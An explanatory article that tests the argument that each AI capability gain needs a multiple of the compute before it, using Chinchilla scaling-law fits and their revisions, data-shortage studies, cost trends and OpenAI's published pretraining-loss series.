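# Compute and energy costs of AI learning: does each capability gain keep costing more?

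## The argument and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The parameters start out random, and a training program changes them little by little, over a very large number of repetitions, until the output becomes useful. Each repetition requires arithmetic, which uses chips, electricity and time.

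Forecasts of AI progress depend a good deal on how these costs grow as models improve. *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do), argues that better performance requires exponential growth in investment and research staff, which will start to hit bottlenecks around 2030. On that view, either AI reaches general intelligence by about then or progress slows significantly.

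### Learning by repetition

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text to predict the next token at each point in a passage. A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes in one step. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then checks which token came next and computes the loss, a measure of the prediction error. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was one in four, the loss is about 1.39; at one in two it is about 0.69, and at complete certainty it is zero. Some writers instead report perplexity, whose natural logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of four means that the model predicts only as well as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely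 tokens. The program uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter so that the loss falls a little. Making these adjustments completes one update, and the program then moves on to more text.

In practice, the program averages the error over a large batch of text before each update to the parameters. Liu and Gore (2026) point out in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the number of tokens therefore equals the number of updates times the batch size in a run that never repeats its text. A developer with more chips can process a bigger batch in the same time, so the amount of arithmetic can increase without training taking longer.

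Compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in FLOP. Pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, a common approximation that Liu and Gore also use. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text thus takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling both the number of parameters and the number of tokens quadruples the compute.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The model gets a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a software bug, and writes a complete attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. A checker scores the attempt, for instance by running the repaired software. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the cycle repeats. The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Pretraining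 provides an error to learn from at every token, whereas RL often provides one score for a whole attempt, and the model must use compute to write that attempt before it can be scored.

### The argument in four steps

The claim that each gain in capability will keep costing more circulates in many partial versions, and no standard statement of the whole exists. A reconstruction that gives it a fair run looks like this:

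1. A model learns through repeated updates to its parameters. Studies of how much a model learns from one RL attempt bear on this step, because they show what a repetition is worth.
2. Each update costs compute, and compute costs energy and time. The relevant evidence is the electricity use of AI chips and the length of training runs.
3. Each further gain needs a multiple of the updates before it: ten times as many, say, where the previous gain had itself taken ten times as many as the one before. Fitted curves test this step. They relate loss to compute, test scores to loss, and pass rates to RL compute.
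4. No change of method removes this pattern. The evidence here is the record of how quickly better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result, along with trials of quite different ways of learning.

If so, each further gain would cost more than the last, and progress would slow or stop when developers ran out of money, power or time.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, but some writers use them as the starting point for larger conclusions. Dettmers, for example, approaches the subject in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from "the physical reality of computation".

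Many researchers support step 3, the need for multiples. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, calculate that halving the loss on a typical fitted curve takes 1,024 times the resources, which they call unsustainable in energy terms. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for older tasks such as image recognition. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept step 3 but draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that shrinking returns to compute will let developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, whose extra spending buys less and less advantage.

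The argument depends most on step 4, which has far fewer defenders. Succi and colleagues do not hold it, since they want research to turn towards methods that use more physical insight, which would make little sense if no method could help. Liu and Gore come closest to defending it. They argue that general features of today's language models fix the rate at which loss falls with compute, whatever the details of data and design. But they present this as a hypothesis that needs more checking, and they hope that studying the current class of models will reveal a better class. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that better algorithms have so far lowered the cost of training without changing how that cost grows, but he allows that some other approach might scale much better. Someone replying to the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI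 may never happen* asserts that "constant factors & exponents both improve over time", which, if true, means step 4 is already false.

The conclusion also does not follow from the steps, because rising cost does not by itself slow progress. If each gain takes ten times the compute of the last and developers can afford ten times as much every two years, a gain still arrives every two years. Progress slows when budgets stop keeping up, so the conclusion needs a further premise about money and power, and that premise depends on what the gains are worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claims in the essay *Three Observations* (2025) that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and so sees no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon. His company depends on such investment, and the essay offers no measurements to support the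 claim, but the argument needs the further premise whether or not he is right.

A "gain" has no natural unit. It could be a halving of the loss, ten more points on an exam, or the ability to finish a job twice as long, and equal steps on one of these scales may be very unequal on another. "Diminishing returns" is also ambiguous. Most people use the phrase for the pattern in step 3, but Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, would reserve it for results that fall short of what the known curves predict. A model can therefore show diminishing returns in the everyday sense while performing exactly as its developers expected.

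### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Claims that AI is getting more expensive and claims that it is getting cheaper are often both right, because they refer to different costs. In *Three Observations*, Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that investment is rising exponentially. The first statement concerns the cost of the next gain, the second concerns the cost of a fixed level of capability, and the third concerns total spending.

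Step 3 describes the cost of the next gain, which is what it would take to go one step further with today's method. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants 7 trillion* puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT models at roughly $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. GPT-3 therefore cost about 100 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 25 times as much as GPT-3. These figures don't measure the cost of the next gain exactly, because each generation also used better methods. With the old methods, the jumps would presumably have cost even more.

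The words "with today's method" matter here. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports a projection that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass only about 80% of a set of test problems, and a trillion-dollar version only 90%. Users had already beaten both figures by finding cleverer ways to apply existing models. The projection may have been a sound estimate of what scale alone would achieve, but it was a poor guide to what the next gain would actually cost.

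The cost of a fixed level is what it takes, in later years, to match something AI could already do. This cost has fallen steeply. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the original training of GPT-2 in 2019, which cost about $43,000, with a new run that took three hours, cost about $73 and scored slightly higher on a group of 22 tests. The 600-fold fall over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, reflects better chips as well as better algorithms. Prices for using models have dropped faster. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracked the price of reaching set scores on six benchmarks and found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The steepest declines were recent, and Epoch AI is unsure that they will last.

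We can learn little about costs at the frontier from these falls in price. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses the falling price of a given capability to answer the worry that reasoning compute, the compute a model uses each time it responds, will remain a burden. This is a good answer for anyone content with the current level of capability, but it leaves open what the next level costs today.

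Total spending is all the money companies spend. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to make more than $720 billion in capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 figure (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, up 84% from a year earlier. Much of this equipment will serve customers, and some of it has nothing to do with training, so the total can rise simply because more people use AI. Even for one model, a careful estimate has to include more than the final training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts hardware, energy and staff for both the experiments and the final run.

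Total expense can be misleading on its own, as Anthropic's accounts show. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier. Revenue rose fourteenfold over the same period, so compute and infrastructure expense fell from about two dollars per dollar of revenue to about 55 cents.

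A hypothetical developer shows how these trends fit together. Suppose that each level of capability takes ten times the compute of the level below, and that the cost of any given level falls 2.5-fold a year, as in Karpathy's comparison. The developer builds level 1 for $10 million, level 2 a year later for $40 million, and level 3 a year after that for $160 million. Over those two years, its yearly spending rises sixteenfold, while the cost of building level 1 falls from $10 million to $1.6 million. The cost of going straight on to the next level rises from $100 million for level 2 at the start to $1.6 billion for level 4 at the end.

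### Logarithmic axes, constant factors and exponents

Nearly all the evidence on how much compute and energy AI learning uses comes as charts with a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal additions (10, 20, 30). On a logarithmic axis, they represent equal multiplications (10, 100, 1,000). Suppose a test score rises from 40 to 50 to 60 as compute goes from 1 to 10 to 100 units. With compute on a logarithmic axis, these results form a straight line, which makes each gain look as easy as the last. On an ordinary axis, if the first ten-point gain took up one centimetre of the chart's width, the second would take up ten centimetres, and a third, reached at 1,000 units, would take up a metre.

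A straight line on a chart where only the compute axis is logarithmic means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. Researchers call this relationship log-linear. It cannot continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum score of 100%. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a curve fitted to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, levels off near 95%, and at the high end a further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. Some of that flattening occurs because few points remain to be gained on the exam.

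When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means a power law, in which each equal multiplication of compute multiplies the error by the same fraction. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), writes the basic scaling law, the formula that relates loss to compute, as

L = L₀ + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is compute and L₀ is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however large the model and its data. The line comes out straight only after subtracting L₀. Turning the formula round gives the compute needed for any chosen loss:

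C = (A / (L − L₀))^(1/α)

A better method can lower A or raise the exponent α. Lowering A divides the compute needed by the same number at every level of performance. This constant-factor improvement shifts the line on the chart without changing its slope, whereas raising α changes the slope. Halving the remaining error, L − L₀, multiplies the compute needed by 2^(1/α), and changing A does not affect that multiple.

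The invented figures below make the contrast concrete. Each level halves the remaining error, and the entries are costs in arbitrary units.

| Level | Today's method | Ten times cheaper at every level | Cost rises more slowly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 270 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 810 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,430 |

With both today's method and the ten-times-cheaper one, each new level costs ten times as much as the one before, which corresponds to an α of about 0.30. The cheaper method therefore reaches exactly one level higher for the same money, at every budget. With the method in the last column, each level costs only three times as much as the one before, an α of about 0.63. This method is the most expensive at first, and it costs more than the ten-times-cheaper method up to level 3. From level 4 it costs less, and the gap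 keeps growing. A laboratory that tested new methods only on small models might well reject it.

Constant factors still matter, because savings can recur. A tenfold saving is enough to reach one more level in the table, so a tenfold saving every few years allows a new level every few years on a flat budget. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that continued progress depends on both the exponent and the rate at which hardware, algorithms and systems keep doubling in efficiency, and it finds no agreed pace for those doublings yet. So even if step 4 is right about the exponent, the cost of reaching each new level need not rise from year to year if savings keep coming fast enough.

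## How much compute it takes to lower prediction error

The best evidence that each gain takes a multiple of the compute before it comes from pretraining, where researchers can train hundreds of small models and see how the loss falls. The formula that most of them use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted the final losses with

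L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect predictor would make because earlier text doesn't fully determine the next word. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters to capture all the patterns in the text. The third is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers usually call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it.

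### The best split between parameters and text

Compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law leaves the loss as a function of N alone. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero, which works out as

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text, so moving compute from one to the other gains nothing. Solving for N and D shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With the published constants those exponents are 0.45 and 0.55, so parameters and text should grow at roughly the same rate. The condition also keeps the two error terms in a fixed ratio. They therefore shrink together, and

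L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

We can halve the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by halving each of its two terms. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the text term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so it must increase about 91-fold. The combined exponent, 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 or about 0.154, gives the same figure.

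Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The law predicts a loss of about 1.94 for this model, of which 0.25 is reducible. Halving the reducible part would take a model with 540 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.4 times the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. The loss would fall to 1.81 and the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. A second halving would multiply the compute by another 91, to about 8,300 times the original, and would lower the loss by only 0.06.

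In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a different split, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Developers get this efficiency gain only once, when they switch to the better split.

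### How later fits change the figure

The 91-fold figure depends on two exponents, and the original estimates of them were poor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the law again. The new constants matched the data better. The original team confirmed that this was mainly because a setting in their fitting program had made it stop too early. The same fault made their error margins implausibly narrow, since margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 in the team's files to 0.28, which raises the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

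Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted the Chinchilla data with several methods and got higher values of β again. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained new models of up to 600 million parameters on a different text dataset. The last three columns below, calculated from each pair of exponents, show how much more of each input it takes to halve the reducible loss.

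| Fit | α | β | E | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 | 7.7× | 11.9× | 91× |
| The same, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 7.7× | 11.4× | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 7.3× | 6.7× | 49× |
| Czech and colleagues, outliers count for less | 0.324 | 0.408 | 1.83 | 8.5× | 5.5× | 46× |
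| Czech and colleagues, least squares | 0.351 | 0.459 | 1.91 | 7.2× | 4.5× | 33× |
| Qin and colleagues, new text | 0.283 | 0.435 | 1.35 | 11.6× | 4.9× | 57× |

The uncertainty within a single fit can be as wide as the spread between fits. Qin and colleagues report 95% intervals for their two exponents, and combining the ends of those intervals gives a range of 28 to 132 times the compute. "Between 30 and 90 times" is a fair summary of the table, though 90 is near the top of the table's range.

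A fit with a smaller multiple in the last column can still imply that a given drop in loss takes more compute, because the fits also differ in E, the loss floor. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss to halve. Starting from the best model that could be trained with Chinchilla's compute, lowering the loss by a further 0.05 would take about 5 times the compute under the printed constants of 2022, about 9 times under those of Besiroglu and colleagues, and about 18 times under the least-squares fit. This order is the reverse of the one in the last column. These estimates also rest on extrapolation. The least-squares fit, for example, used no run above 10^21 FLOP, and even Chinchilla's compute was almost 600 times that limit.

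Other sources of doubt matter less. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the choice of count hardly affected the constants or the usual advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A poor split of compute between model size and training data also wastes fairly little. Czech and colleagues estimate that a common shortcut for finding the best split would have wasted 6.5% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model, or about $1.4 million. If the trial models' sizes are centred on the best size at every compute budget, the shortcut's error only multiplies the recommended size by a constant. If they drift off centre as compute rises, the shortcut also distorts the exponents that set the best split, and the error grows with scale.

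Some estimates are much larger. The figure from Succi and colleagues, 1,024 times the compute to halve the error, corresponds to an exponent of 0.1. The exponent of 0.057 that Gundlach and colleagues quote from Kaplan's work implies about 190,000 times. Fitting a power law to the whole loss, without first subtracting the part that never shrinks, gives exponents this small because that part makes up most of a good model's loss. The fits in the table are the better guide to the reducible part.

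### Why the error follows a power law

Part of the explanation is ordinary sampling error. When we estimate how often one word follows another by counting examples, the error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as much text. Thompson and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on compute. They argued that deep learning works well when a model has more parameters than data points, so the parameters must grow along with the data. Halving the error then takes four times the data and four times the parameters, which requires 16 times the compute. Compute therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error.

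They attribute this heavy use of compute to flexibility. They simulated a problem with 1,000 possible causes, of which only ten mattered. A method that knew the right ten from the start needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy, while a fully flexible method needed 1,500. Regularization, which penalises needless complexity, cut that to 175, though it reduced compute much less than it reduced data. Correct prior knowledge can evidently replace many observations.

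The exponents in the table above imply that the compute needed grows as the 5th to 6.5th power of the reduction in error, somewhat faster than the fourth power predicted from sampling error. The comparison is loose because the theory uses a different measure of error. Sampling error alone therefore doesn't explain the rate, and several researchers look for the rest of the explanation in the properties of language.

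*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. A model can use a weak relation only when it stands out from the sampling noise, which falls as 1/√P for a training text of P tokens. If the strength of the relation falls with distance n as n^(−b), the farthest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2b)). With b = 1, using context twice as far back therefore takes four times the text. If, in addition, the uncertainty about the next word that context beyond distance n could still remove falls as n^(−g), the reducible loss falls as P^(−g/(2b)).

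One can measure both b and g from the text, without fitting a scaling law. For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, g is about 0.325, so doubling the usable context removes about a fifth of the remaining uncertainty. The predicted rates closely matched the learning curves of two kinds of language model on TinyStories and Wikipedia articles. The experiments were small, and only the amount of text limited performance, so they explain the text term of the Chinchilla law but not the parameter term. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within its useful distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for simpler methods such as shallow networks.

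A related family of explanations starts from how rare some words, facts and skills are. Under Zipf's law, the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. If facts and skills are distributed in the same way, a model soon learns the common ones, and each further batch is rarer and needs more text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from word frequencies by way of vocabulary growth, but doesn't explain why the unpredictability of language follows a power law. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the link from power laws in data to power laws in loss has been proved for linear and kernel regression, which are much simpler than language models. Power laws in the data may not even be necessary. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have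 found power-law learning on random walks over graphs, where the data have no obvious power law.

These theories matter for step 4 of the argument, that no change of method removes the pattern, because the exponent could change under either one. If the exponent comes from the text, better text might change it, but a better network of the same general kind will not. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and colleagues, who made error fall faster than the power law predicts by selecting which examples to train on. If the exponent comes from general features of today's models, as Liu and Gore argue, changing it would require a different class of model.

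### An early forecast of the bill

Thompson and colleagues also compared their fourth-power bound with practice, using 1,058 papers in five areas, including image classification, question answering and translation. Many of the papers gave no details of the compute they used, and the main estimate for ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, is based on 51 models. It found that compute had grown with about the ninth power of performance (95% interval 7 to 13.9). At the ninth power, halving the error takes 512 times the compute. For object detection and translation, they found powers of around 50, which would make further progress impractical.

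In 2020 the best ImageNet error was 11.5%, and reaching it cost about $1 million. Extrapolating the trends, they calculated that reaching 5% would cost about $100 billion and reaching 1% would cost $10^20, far more than the world economy produces in a year. They gave these figures to show that methods would have to change, not because they expected anyone to pay such sums.

The forecast was less reliable than the ninth-power estimate suggests. A rise from $1 million to $100 billion is a factor of 100,000, which fits a power of about 14. The researchers found that power using a cruder measure, the hardware time reported for just 13 models. At the ninth power, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times the compute and cost around $2 billion.

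Gwern criticized Thompson and colleagues' method in a comment under the forum post *preprint the computational limits of deep learning*. By July 2020, other researchers had published controlled experiments in which they scaled up a fixed design and measured the result precisely. Gwern wrote that Thompson and colleagues had cited none of these "in favor of grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature". Another reader replied that the paper did discuss such work, and Gwern answered that this was true only of the July 2022 version, which came two years after the comment.

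The criticism is largely right. Published models differ in design, data and date as well as in compute, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet error. Errors in the compute estimates also flatten the fitted line, which raises the estimated power. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to allow for better algorithms, the dependence on compute was just as strong. But controlled comparisons such as the Chinchilla experiments give much more direct evidence. Those experiments also showed a power law, though with a power far lower than the estimates of 50.

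Gundlach and colleagues quote a 2022 fit for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, that shows what went wrong with the ImageNet forecast. In this fit, the error levels off at about 9%. Halving the error above that floor takes only about seven times the compute, so progress took much less compute than the ninth power implied. No amount of compute brings the error below the floor, so a target of 5% is out of reach. Mislabelled or ambiguous photographs can produce a floor like this, in which case the floor reflects problems with the test more than limits of the models. Developers also kept paying despite the broader warning that costs would soon become prohibitive. GPT-4 cost about 100 times the $1 million of the 2020 baseline.

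### Shrinking returns and cheaper rivals

Gundlach and colleagues write the Chinchilla law in terms of compute alone, as L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where L is the loss and C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, which is the part above 1.7. After a tenfold increase, one more unit of compute lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much as before.

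They then imagine two developers who both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Each year, better chips multiply the compute a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply the effective compute by another 2.8. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000 a run, while the leader spends about 3.6 times as much every year. Under these assumptions, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has shrunk to about 0.09, although the leader now spends over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. The gap shrinks because both developers are approaching the same minimum loss, which leaves the leader less and less room to improve.

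This result depends on everyone sharing improvements in algorithms, which leading companies have reason to keep secret. It also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed distribution of human-written text, which contains only so much to learn. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure what happens when models learn from reinforcement learning or from AI-written text, because what a model learns then matters as well as how well it learns.

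*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same group, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that stops at 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which is itself extremely slow. For example, a programmer who wants fewer mistakes on jobs of a fixed length will eventually see little difference between the cheap model and the expensive one, but a programmer who wants to hand over ever longer jobs will keep seeing a difference.

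Under the Chinchilla law, whether the leading developer's advantage shrinks depends on how progress is measured. The gap in loss closes because loss has a floor. But the leader keeps pulling ahead if progress is counted in halvings of the reducible loss, the part above that floor, because each increase in compute by a factor of about 90 adds another halving, without limit. Shrinking returns in loss are therefore well supported, but whether returns also shrink in anything people want depends on how loss relates to usefulness.

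### When text runs short

Everything so far assumes that developers can always find more text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla law treats every training token as unique, although developers often reuse good text because it is scarce. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, cutting the reducible loss to a quarter would take about 200 trillion tokens under the constants published in 2022, and about 29 trillion under the least-squares fit of 2026. The revised exponents therefore reduce the shortage but don't eliminate it.

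The cheapest response to a shortage of fresh text is to repeat the text already available. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the standard finding from 2023 that about four passes over the same text, or epochs, do almost no harm compared with fresh text, and that worthwhile gains continue until about 16. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly by training models on repeated text and finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs with 300 tokens per parameter.

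Further repetition eventually raises the loss. For a collection of 500 million tokens, the study's fitted curves put the lowest loss at a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Within the range studied, every way of using more compute than that raised the loss. With twice as much text, the best point moved to 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, which takes nearly four times the compute. The amount of compute a developer can usefully apply thus grows roughly as the square of the amount of text. Once a developer reaches that limit, no amount of additional compute will lower the loss further with the same text and method.

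Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, but they cite other work in which stronger regularization, or averaging several models, reduced the lowest loss achievable with a fixed collection of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise treats regularization as one of the things that a developer with plenty of compute and little text should adjust. Chai and Xiong's models were also small, at 2 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact limit for a frontier model is unknown.

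Qin and colleagues studied paraphrasing as well as repetition. A small language model rewrote each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. With both methods, the benefit levelled off as they added more text, and it levelled off sooner for larger models. According to their fitted formula, endless repetition for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter is worth about four times the original text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it is worth only about one and a half times the original text, and paraphrasing is worth almost nothing. The estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model are extrapolations, because it is more than ten times the size of their largest model. A better paraphraser might do better. They cite a study by Kang and colleagues in which a training mix with about 30% rephrased text sped up training by a factor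 of 5 to 10.

Qin and colleagues find that repeated text loses value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find that it gains value. Chai and Xiong's measurement deserves more weight because they compared actual training runs, whereas Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted law, and small errors in such a law can change the answer substantially. The form of Qin and colleagues' law also cannot represent a run in which repetition leaves the model worse off than a single pass, which happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check.

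Synthetic data, meaning training material that AI models produce, is most promising where a computer can check the result. A model can write many mathematics problems and solutions, and the developer keeps only those that pass the check. Developers can therefore relieve part of the data shortage by using more compute. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. The formula C = 6ND leaves out both the compute used to generate data and the money spent on outside data.

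People disagree about whether money can solve the rest of the problem. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", and expects AI to find methods that learn from far less data, as people do. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, says the work depends on a few human experts and that rushing it produces "slop". Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough material to begin, and the first attempt to train on it would fail.

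## How much capability lower prediction error brings

The fits in the previous section give the compute needed for a certain drop in loss, but not how much useful ability that drop brings. A small drop might turn a model that writes faulty programs into one that writes working ones, or it might only improve the model's guesses about punctuation. So even if each further drop in loss takes more compute, each further gain in useful ability doesn't necessarily, and step 3 of the argument needs evidence on how loss and ability are related.

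Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026, as part of a debate about whether AI developers should agree to limit how far their models advance.

### Why better prediction should help

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for watching loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most techniques for improving AI only harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a program to compress a very large body of text.

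Compression and prediction are the same problem. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, a well-designed code can store that token in two bits. If the probability is one in two, the code needs one bit. The average number of bits per token is the loss divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A better predictor can therefore compress the same text further, but only by using regularities that a worse one missed.

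Some of these regularities are shallow and others are not. In a computer program, predicting a closing bracket takes little insight, but predicting the right variable for the next line may require following the whole calculation. Loss is an average over both kinds of token, so very different improvements can lower it by the same amount. A drop of 0.022, about what OpenAI's models achieved in a typical year before 2026, could mean that the model raised its probability for every correct token by about 2%, which few users would notice. It could also mean that the model improved on only one token in a hundred, raising the correct token's probability there from 10% to 90%, which could decide whether the program works.

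So we can't tell from the loss alone which abilities a model has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Loss is still useful inside a company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling study, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast covers general strength and doesn't identify the specific things the model will be able to do.

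### OpenAI's loss since 2022

Pachocki published the loss of the base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, which it took from its own codebase and kept out of training.

Two days later, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the series of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. They describe the acceleration as very striking. At the fitted rates, the loss fell by less than 0.1 from 2022 to the break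 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

The straight line through the earlier years leaves out some variation between models. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a bigger model.

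### More compute or better methods

OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, so it doesn't show how much compute each improvement took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP on that axis, which would do much to explain the break. If the 2026 models lay on an extension of the old line, OpenAI would simply have used more compute. If they lay below it by the same proportion everywhere, better methods would have reduced the compute needed by a constant factor. If the gap widened with compute, that would suggest a better exponent and cast doubt on step 4 of the argument, that no change of method removes the pattern. Distinguishing the last two cases requires training models of several sizes with both the old and the new method, because a single large model gives only one point.

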